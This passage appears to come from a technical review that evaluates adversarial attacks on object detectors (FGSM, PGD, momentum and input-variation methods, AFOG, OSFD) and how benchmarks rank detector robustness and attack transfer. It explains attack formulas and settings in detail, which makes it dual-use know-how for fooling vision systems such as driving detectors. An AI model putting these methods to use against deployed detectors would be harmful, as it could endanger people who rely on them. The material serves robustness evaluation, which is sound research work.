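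Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO were among the best detectors on clean images, but the developers lacked the computing power to attack them. Leaving out the top of a range usually weakens a correlation. If these models are missing only from the 20-step results, the two correlations cover different sets of detectors, which could help explain why only the FGSM scores followed clean mAP. If they are missing from both sets of results, their absence can't explain that difference.

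Finally, the same 20 steps may be a strong attack on one design and a weak one on another. The scores would then vary for reasons unrelated to robustness, which would also weaken the correlation with clean mAP, and neither test would give the true ranking.

### Levelling off after ten steps

In DetecBench, the attacks seemed to level off after about ten steps, and the comparisons use the 20-step scores. DetecBench also cites two earlier papers as evidence that 20 steps are enough. One, by Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, is about optical flow (estimating motion between video frames). The other, by Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, is about tasks that predict a value for every pixel. Neither is about detectors, so the case for stopping at 20 rests mainly on DetecBench's own curves.

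For undefended detectors, those curves are reasonable evidence that more steps of the same attack would change little. With α = 2.55, a pixel value can cross its whole interval in seven steps, so 20 steps leave plenty of room for corrections. But a curve can also be level because the attack has stalled, as happened with RobustDet, whose score fell to almost nothing when the attack used smaller steps.

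SemSegBench reports a case in which a 20-step ranking was wrong. Mask2Former, a segmentation model, seemed slightly more robust than the others under 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255. To check whether the attack was at fault, SemSegBench compared it with SegFormer using 40 steps and ε = 2/255. Mean IoU, which measures how well the predicted regions match the true ones, was 3.8% for SegFormer and 0.35% for Mask2Former. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so Mask2Former's true score at the larger budget can't exceed 0.35%. SemSegBench concluded that Mask2Former was harder to attack but not more robust.

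Defended models can require even stronger attacks to evaluate. According to the same benchmark, an adversarially trained segmentation network from Croce, Singh and Hein kept a mean IoU of 43.7% under a ten-step attack and 34.6% under a suite of attacks with 100 steps. The suite also used several losses, so the nine-point difference doesn't come from the steps alone. Still, evaluators should recheck DetecBench's stopping point before applying it to defended detectors.

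### One generic attack for every design

The developers chose BIM and PGD because both work on every architecture and because they wanted to rank detectors against each other, not find each one's worst case. This is sensible for a benchmark of 61 detectors, since attacks such as DAG and RAP work only on two-stage ones. They acknowledge that generic attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection, and they plan to add attacks designed for it, including DAG.

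Ranking detectors still requires the attack to come about equally close to the worst case on each one. If two detectors have true scores of 2 and 5, and the attack overstates the first by ten points and the second by one, their order reverses. Using the same code and settings for every detector doesn't prevent this, because each has its own training loss.

Transformer detectors are likely to show such errors, because the matches between their predictions and objects can change during an attack and make its steps undo each other. In an example image from DetecBench, PGD made Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, report objects that weren't there, whereas blur and fog mainly made it miss real ones. We would expect extra objects from an attack that raises the scores of predictions whose target is "no object".

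Nguyen and colleagues found another sign of this when they tested seven detectors with EBAD, an attack designed for black-box use, on 500 COCO images. When the attack used the target's own gradients, it lowered the mAP of a small YOLOv3 by 43% but that of DETR by only 8%. Perturbations computed on RetinaNet lowered DETR's mAP by slightly more, 8.8%. The difference is too small to mean much on 500 images, but a white-box attack should have a clear advantage. DETR may therefore have done well partly because the attack was poor.

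Segmentation research gives an idea of how much a better loss can strengthen an attack. CosPGD, by Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, weights each pixel by how well its prediction agrees with the correct answer. With ten steps, it reduced an undefended segmentation network's mean IoU to 0.13%, compared with 4.14% for BIM. On two adversarially trained versions of the network, mean IoU was about four points lower under CosPGD than under BIM. These differences are small next to the clean scores of about 75%, but they could easily change the ranking of models with similar scores.

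### One query and ten on two detectors

Nguyen and colleagues also compared attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 after one query and after ten. They count one query each time the attack reads the detector's output and updates the perturbation. They stopped at ten because a defender could notice thousands of queries. That reason is good when the attacker has to use someone else's system, but a white-box attacker can run the attack on a private copy.

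The table gives mAP on COCO with ε = 10/255. CAT is another attack designed for black-box use, and here it computed its perturbations on both detectors together.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, 1 query | 10 queries | YOLOv3, 1 query | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 58.1 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| TOG, untargeted | 48.3 | 25.8 | 45.0 | 21.7 |
| TOG, vanishing | 44.8 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| TOG, fabrication | 51.4 | 45.0 | 45.6 | 38.3 |
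| CAT | 54.4 | 48.4 | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| EBAD | 44.0 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 41.2 |

Faster R-CNN has a higher mAP than YOLOv3 in every row, whatever the number of queries, so one query is enough to rank the two correctly by mAP. This is an easy case, because Faster R-CNN starts more than five points ahead. If the evaluator instead compares the share of mAP each detector loses, the ranking changes with the number of queries. After one untargeted query, Faster R-CNN has lost 17% and YOLOv3 15%, so YOLOv3 looks slightly more robust. After ten, they have lost 56% and 59%, so Faster R-CNN looks slightly more robust. Both gaps are small, but a robustness ranking can depend on the score as well as the number of steps.

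One query also gives a poor ranking of the attacks. EBAD does the most damage to both detectors after one query, but it falls to fourth on YOLOv3 after ten. The untargeted attack is third on both detectors after one query and by far the strongest after ten.

The single TOG query was probably weaker than a full FGSM step. Changing every pixel value by 10 gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 28 decibels. On Faster R-CNN, the one-query TOG images had a PSNR of nearly 33 decibels, or a root-mean-square change of just under 6. Uniform random noise between −10 and 10 would give almost the same value, which suggests that the attack began at a random point and then took one small step. Noise with the same limit lowered mAP by 6% on Faster R-CNN and 3% on YOLOv3, so the gradient step caused most of the drop in mAP. Even so, the gap between one query and ten probably overstates the gap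 between FGSM and ten-step PGD.

EBAD did slightly less damage with more queries. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons: EBAD's version of PGD targets label accuracy rather than mAP, and they saw its average perturbation shrink from 10 to about 5 over successive steps. The published PSNR values don't support the second reason for the difference between one query and ten. On Faster R-CNN, PSNR was 32.05 decibels after one query and 31.83 after ten, whereas halving the perturbation would have raised it by about six decibels. The first reason is the better explanation.

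A query can involve more than one gradient step. One EBAD query on Faster R-CNN took 5.1 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for one query of untargeted TOG, so EBAD probably computed several gradients per query. Its scores therefore can't measure the effect of one gradient step.

### Two driving detectors

The one-step test gave the better comparison in one case from a benchmark for self-driving cars. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked two undefended detectors that estimate objects' 3D positions from camera images. One is FCOS3D. The other has the same initials as projected gradient descent, so they call it PGD-Det. They used street scenes from the nuScenes dataset, with ε = 5. On nuScenes, mAP depends on the distance between the predicted and true centres on the ground rather than on IoU. C&W (Carlini–Wagner)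 is another gradient-based attack.

| Attack | FCOS3D | PGD-Det |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.80 | 31.74 |
| FGSM | 8.30 | 8.77 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 3.90 | 19.61 |
| C&W | 2.59 | 2.71 |

Ten steps did more damage than one on FCOS3D, as expected, but much less on PGD-Det. On a second score, which also accounts for the size and orientation of the boxes, PGD-Det again did worse under one-step FGSM (17.99) than under ten-step PGD (31.42). C&W reduced PGD-Det's mAP to 2.71, so the ten-step result overstates its robustness by at least 16.9 points.

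Li and colleagues noticed that PGD had less effect on PGD-Det, so they varied the number of steps. Both detectors did worse with more steps, and FCOS3D fell further. They treat this as a difference in how the two detectors respond to the attack. They don't give the step size, which could explain part of the result. With α = 0.2, for instance, ten steps could move a pixel value by only 2 of the permitted 5, not counting the random start. But too small a step size should also have protected FCOS3D, unless PGD-Det needs a larger perturbation before it fails. The table may also have the PGD and FGSM rows swapped for PGD-Det, since swapping them back would restore the usual pattern.

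If the figures are right, the two detectors scored within half a point of each other under FGSM and under C&W, the strongest of the three attacks, but almost 16 points apart under ten-step PGD. An evaluator who used only PGD would have chosen PGD-Det in the mistaken belief that it was much more robust.

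## Strong attacks that do not carry over to another detector

An attacker often lacks white-box access to a deployed detector and has to rely on transfer from a substitute model. White-box strength may then be the wrong measure, because an attack that defeats one detector poses little threat if it fails on another. Winter and colleagues left two strong white-box attacks out of their main benchmark for this reason. In the first large experiment on transfer, which used classifiers, one-step attacks even seemed to transfer better than multi-step ones.

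### One-step images on other classifiers

In their ImageNet study, Kurakin and colleagues compared four networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third version with a different activation function, and Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images on one network with ε = 16, kept those that it classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and measured how often the other networks also misclassified the attacked images. Across pairs of networks, the rate was 47% to 59% for FGSM and 30% to 46% for BIM. The iterative attack towards the least likely class fooled the attacked network more than 99% of the time, but its images fooled the others only 9% to 15% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues suggested, without investigating further, that stronger attacks might transfer less well, perhaps because iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one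 network.

Part of the gap in transfer rate between FGSM and BIM arises because the rate counts only images that fooled the source network. BIM fools that network on more images, including difficult ones that are less likely to fool a second network, and these lower its transfer rate. When Kurakin and colleagues counted all the attacked images, the other networks' error rates were 45% to 55% under FGSM and 40% to 51% under BIM. For transfer between the two ordinary copies of Inception v3, the error rates under the two attacks differed by only one or two points.

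FGSM's advantage over BIM was clearer in top-5 error, which counts an error only if the correct class is not among the network's five highest-ranked classes. Across all the attacked images, this error rate was 22% to 30% under FGSM and 13% to 19% under BIM. One-step images therefore transferred better, but by a smaller margin than in the filtered figures.

Increasing the perturbation size also made the attack transfer better, though it barely changed the white-box result. When ε rose from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source network grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled a second network grew by more than 20%.

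### Overfitting and perturbation size

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017, a different group from the one behind RobustDet) developed the overfitting explanation. It compares making an adversarial example to training a model, with the attacked network in the role of the training data. FGSM underfits because it assumes that the loss is linear over a long distance. BIM can overfit because it follows the gradient at every step and may end on a peak that exists only in the source network's loss. Separately trained networks learn similar decision boundaries around an image, but the small irregularities in those boundaries differ, so a perturbation that depends on one network's irregularities fails on other networks.

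Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with one to ten steps of BIM at ε = 16. With more steps, the attack's success rate on three other networks gradually fell, as the overfitting account predicts.

Their step size allows another explanation. They set α to ε divided by the number of steps, so with ε = 16, each step of a ten-step attack moves a pixel value by 1.6. A value reaches the limit of 16 only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all ten steps. With seven positive steps and three negative ones, it ends up only 6.4 from where it started. FGSM moves every value with a nonzero gradient by the full 16. More steps therefore tend to produce smaller perturbations, which transfer less well. Dong and colleagues mention perturbation size as a possible reason for the success of their method, which keeps the direction of the steps more consistent. Comparing attacks whose perturbations have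 the same average size would separate the two effects.

### Momentum and input variation

That method adds momentum to BIM. It keeps a running total g of past gradients and uses the sign of the total for each step:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives every step's gradient the same weight. The decay factor μ controls how much of the gradient accumulated from earlier steps is kept. Transfer was best with μ at about 1, and at exactly 1 the attack adds up all the scaled gradients. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value are 3, 2 and −1 in the first three steps. BIM moves the value up twice and then down. The momentum attack with μ = 1 follows the running totals, 3, 5 and 4, so it moves the value up all three times, and a brief irregularity in the source network's loss does not reverse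 the search.

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) borrowed a remedy for overfitting from ordinary training. Developers often train networks on randomly altered copies of images so that the networks don't memorise details. The attack alters its own input in a similar way. At each step, with a probability of one half, it enlarges the image by a random amount of up to about 10% and pads it with zeros at random positions to a fixed size. It then computes the gradient on the result. This gives little advantage to perturbations that work only when every pixel lines up exactly with the source network's filters.

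Xie and colleagues made adversarial examples on Inception v3 with ε = 15, using 5,000 images that all the tested networks classified correctly. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that fooled each network. The last column is for an Inception v3 trained with ensemble adversarial training.

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
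|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| BIM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| BIM with input variation | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| BIM with both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

All four iterative attacks have the same white-box score, but their success rates on Inception v4 range from 14.8% to 63.9%. This supports the claim that white-box strength is a poor predictor of transfer. It doesn't support using one-step attacks instead, because the attacks that transferred best also took many steps.

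When Dong and colleagues attacked three networks at once by averaging their logits, even plain BIM transferred better than FGSM to a fourth network. Depending on which network was left out of the attack, BIM succeeded on it between 43.5% and 72.1% of the time, FGSM between 35.9% and 45.7%, and BIM with momentum between 69.6% and 87.9%. A perturbation that must work on three networks is less influenced by irregularities in any one network's loss.

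*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input variation can reduce transfer when the substitute network is adversarially robust, and that the resizing causes most of this reduction.

### AFOG: an attention map for the attacker

By the early 2020s, the most accurate detectors were transformers, and attacks designed for older detectors often worked poorly on them. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, proposed an iterative white-box attack that works on both kinds. Their attack, AFOG, learns two arrays together: a perturbation P, and an attention map A that strengthens or weakens P at each pixel. The attacked image is

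x′ = Π(x + A · P)

where the multiplication is separate for each pixel. A starts at 1 everywhere, and P starts as random noise between −ε and ε. Each step runs the detector on x′, computes a loss that measures how far its boxes and classes have moved from its output on the clean image, and updates both arrays:

- A ← A + α_A · normalise(∂L/∂A)
- P ← P + α_P · sign(∂L/∂P)

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel value, the chain rule gives ∂L/∂P = gA and ∂L/∂A = gP. As long as A is positive, gA has the same sign as g, so the update to P is an ordinary PGD step. The map A grows where P points in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks where P points the other way. It grows fastest where both the gradient and the perturbation are large. The projection still limits the change to each pixel value to ε, so the map can bring an important pixel to that limit sooner but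 can't raise the limit.

Yahn and colleagues used ten steps with ε = 0.031, or about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, against twelve transformer detectors on COCO. These are some of the mAP scores, including those for a vanishing version of the attack:

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG, vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 backbone | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| DINO, Swin-L backbone | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
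| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 |
| DINO, EVA backbone | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 |

DINO is a successor to DETR, and its EVA version has over a billion parameters. The vanishing attack did more damage than an attack on the ordinary loss on eleven of the twelve detectors, and by a very large margin on AlignDETR and DETA. This may be because changes in box matching cause later steps of the ordinary-loss attack to undo earlier ones, although Yahn and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

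The attention map contributed less to the attack than the iterative search did. Removing the map weakened the attack by 15.1% on average and by 30.6% on InternImage, the detector where it helped most. The full attack lowered InternImage's mAP from 56.9 to 7.3. If the 30.6% is relative to InternImage's score under the attack without the attention map, that score was about 10.5, so the map accounts for roughly three of the 50 points lost.

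Yahn and colleagues also compared AFOG with eleven earlier attacks. On a Swin detector, AFOG reduced mAP to 7.3 and the next strongest attack reduced it to 42.3, which they reported as an 82.7% improvement. The two attacks had different access, because the earlier one computed its perturbations on another detector, whereas AFOG used the target's own gradients. The comparison with TOG on older detectors is fairer, because both attacks had white-box access and the same ε. The mAP was lower under AFOG than under TOG on Faster R-CNN (2.38 against 2.64) and SSD300 (0.50 against 0.86), but higher on YOLOv3 (2.28 against 0.56).

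### Another YOLOv3 and a resized image

Winter and colleagues tried to compare recent attacks under the same conditions. They tested COCO-trained detectors on the VOC 2007 images and counted a box as correct at an IoU above 0.5. They considered including TOG, which attacks a detector's training loss, and first ran it against two implementations of YOLOv3, computing the perturbations on the one from TOG's code.

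| Attack | mAP on the YOLOv3 it was made on | mAP on the other YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelling, most likely class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The untargeted attack removed almost all of the first detector's mAP but only about a fifth of the second's, although both have the same design. Fabrication was by far the weakest attack on the first detector, but it transferred slightly better than either mislabelling attack. The two implementations have different weights and may also prepare images differently, so the result doesn't show which difference made the attacks weaker on the second detector.

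Even against the same detector, AFOG lost most of its effect when Winter and colleagues returned the attacked images to their original dimensions. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 30, nearly four times the budget in its own paper. It reduced DETR's mAP from 80.3 on clean images to 13.23 on attacked images at the size the attack had resized them to. At the original dimensions, DETR's mAP on the attacked images was 66.56.

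Resizing blends neighbouring pixels. If it merges a pixel that an attack raised by 30 with one that the attack lowered by 30, the changes cancel. AFOG computes each pixel's change at one resolution, and its loss does not reward patterns that survive at another resolution.

Both scores are correct, but they apply to different attackers. An attacker who can feed pixels straight into the network can lower DETR's mAP to 13.23. One who has to supply a photograph at its original size gets 66.56 with this attack, but could probably lower the score further by including the resizing in the gradient computation or by varying the image size at each step. The 66.56 is therefore only an upper bound on DETR's mAP against the second attacker, and probably a loose one.

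### OSFD: distorting the backbone's features

Detectors differ greatly in how they turn features into boxes but much less in how they extract features. In *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined more than 40 detectors and found that over 80% used a ResNet-family backbone. They also found that perturbations transferred well between detectors with the same backbone.

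Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, built an attack on this similarity. Their method, OSFD, ignores the detector's boxes and labels when it computes the loss and works on the backbone's features instead. It raises

L = Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ [Fᵢⱼ(T(x′)) − k · Fᵢⱼ(x)]²

Here Fᵢⱼ is the j-th feature value at stage i of the backbone, Nᵢ is the number of values at that stage, and k is a constant of at least 1. T randomly alters the attacked image. It rotates the image slightly around the centre of an object or of the image, or enlarges it by an amount that depends on an object's size. It then blurs the result.

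The multiplier k makes the attack suppress objects. Backbone features tend to be large where there is an object and close to zero elsewhere. Suppose a feature has a value of 2 on a dog and k is 3, the default. At the start, the feature has nearly the same value in the attacked image, so subtracting k times the original value gives about 2 − 6 = −4. The quickest way to increase the square of this difference is to lower the feature. With k = 1 and no random alteration, the difference would start close to zero and the attack would have almost no gradient to follow.

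The effect reverses next to the object. Rotating or enlarging the image moves some of the dog's features to places where the clean image had almost none. Suppose a feature is 1 in the altered image and 0.1 in the clean one. The difference is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the attack raises this feature further. The attack therefore weakens the dog's features and makes its surroundings look more like objects, so the detector both misses objects and predicts false boxes.

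Ding and colleagues tested OSFD on 2,000 VOC images and added momentum and input variation to the competing attacks as well. With these additions, even TOG transferred well in some cases. Perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN reduced DETR's mAP from 62.3 to 5.8 and FCOS's from 58.4 to 2.4. TOG transferred poorly between the two YOLOv3 implementations, but these results show that its loss doesn't always lead to poor transfer. The source detector also mattered. When Ding and colleagues computed the perturbations on YOLOv3, the same improved TOG reduced DETR's mAP only to 37.0.

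OSFD's feature loss improved transfer further. With perturbations from the same Faster R-CNN and the same momentum and input variation, the other seven detectors averaged 13.0 mAP under TOG and 5.8 under OSFD's loss. OSFD's own rotation, resizing and blurring lowered the average to 3.9.

### Seven detectors and the gap at DINO

OSFD also transferred best in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost. CAA, a mislabelling attack, computed its perturbations on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together, with ε set to 30.

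| Detector | Backbone | CAA | OSFD made on YOLOv3 | OSFD made on Faster R-CNN | OSFD made on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 95.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 10.6 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 15.8 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 |
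| DINO | Swin-L | 3.8 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

CAA and the OSFD attack made on Faster R-CNN each removed 95.7% of that detector's mAP in the white-box setting. On YOLOX, which neither attack used as a source, CAA removed 10.6% of the mAP and OSFD removed 70.2%, a difference that could not be predicted from their equal white-box scores.

On the four fully convolutional detectors (the first four rows), OSFD removed more than 70% of the mAP in every case except one on YOLOv3, where it removed 67.3%. DINO lost between 15.4% and 40.2%. Winter and colleagues' results point to a narrower difference than the gap they describe between convolutional and transformer detectors. DETR is also a transformer detector, and it lost about 90% whichever source the attack used. Mask R-CNN, whose transformer backbone is from the same Swin family as DINO's, lost at least 77.6%.

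The backbone may explain part of the pattern. DETR uses the same ResNet-50 backbone as the Faster R-CNN on which OSFD computed some of the perturbations. The attack that damaged DINO most was computed on Mask R-CNN, the only source detector with a Swin backbone. But DINO's Swin-L is much larger than Mask R-CNN's Swin-T, and DINO is also newer and more accurate than most of the other detectors, so the benchmark can't show which of these differences protected it.

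### What ε hides

OSFD may transfer better because it changes the image more. Comparing ε settings can't test this, because EBAD, CAA and OSFD each apply ε differently. Winter and colleagues therefore measured how much the finished images had changed. Their measures included LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person by comparing their features inside a neural network.

OSFD had the smallest maximum change to any pixel value in the benchmark, at 7, but its images made on YOLOv3 had an LPIPS score of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for EBAD at ε = 10. Winter and colleagues confirmed by eye that OSFD's changes were easier to see. OSFD attacks backbone features directly, so LPIPS, which is based on features, may exaggerate its effect somewhat.

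CAA with ε = 30 scored 0.31, in the range where Winter and colleagues could see distortions. Its perturbations were therefore larger than OSFD's by both measures but transferred much less, so size can't explain OSFD's advantage.

### Fine-tuning on ready-made attack images

Transfer may also account for some of the strong defence results in the same benchmark. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on a fixed set of attacked images, whereas standard adversarial training makes new perturbations as the weights change. Fine-tuning on OSFD images raised the detector's mAP from 6.6 to 69.1 under OSFD and from 12.3 to 73.9 under CAA with ε = 10, while its mAP on clean images fell from 75.8 to 73.5.

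These scores are far better than those of detectors trained and tested on fresh white-box attacks. The 73.9 is higher than the clean score, so the CAA images did not really test this detector. Even fine-tuning on clean images raised mAP under EBAD with ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the detector's better fit to the VOC images.

A simpler explanation may be that the attacks on the test images were computed on the original YOLOv3 and not on each fine-tuned version. The test would then have measured how well the attacks transfer from the old weights to the new ones. Running the attacks again on each fine-tuned detector would show how much of the robustness is real.

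### Brittle attacks and robust detectors

The transfer result is the relevant measure for estimating the damage from an outside attacker with a particular substitute model. There is less reason to prefer it to white-box tests in general. A transferred perturbation that fools a detector proves a weakness, as any successful attack does, but one that fails usually shows only that the attack was brittle.

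Winter and colleagues tested DINO only with perturbations made on other detectors, and acknowledge that this partly explains its apparent robustness. Yahn and colleagues directly attacked a DINO with the same type of backbone, using ten steps and a budget of about 8, and reduced its mAP on COCO from 56.8 to 7.3, a loss of 87%. The two studies used different software and test images, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a loss that large shows that the design itself does not resist attack. DetecBench also attacked DINO directly.

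A low transfer result isn't a safe upper limit on the damage an outside attacker can do, either. DINO's loss under OSFD rose from 15.4% to 40.2% when only the source detector changed. An attacker could also compute perturbations on several detectors together, as Dong and colleagues did with classifiers, or include another Swin-based detector. If the operator runs a public model without retraining it, the attacker can download the same weights and has white-box access.

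An attacker who can submit images to the target can also start with perturbations computed on other detectors and improve them using only the target's predictions. The method by Liang and colleagues does this by keeping a population of candidate perturbations and combining and randomly altering the best ones. In the comparison by Yahn and colleagues, it reduced DETR's mAP to 6.0, close to the 4.1 under AFOG, though it used a larger budget (about 13) and more than 3,000 iterations.
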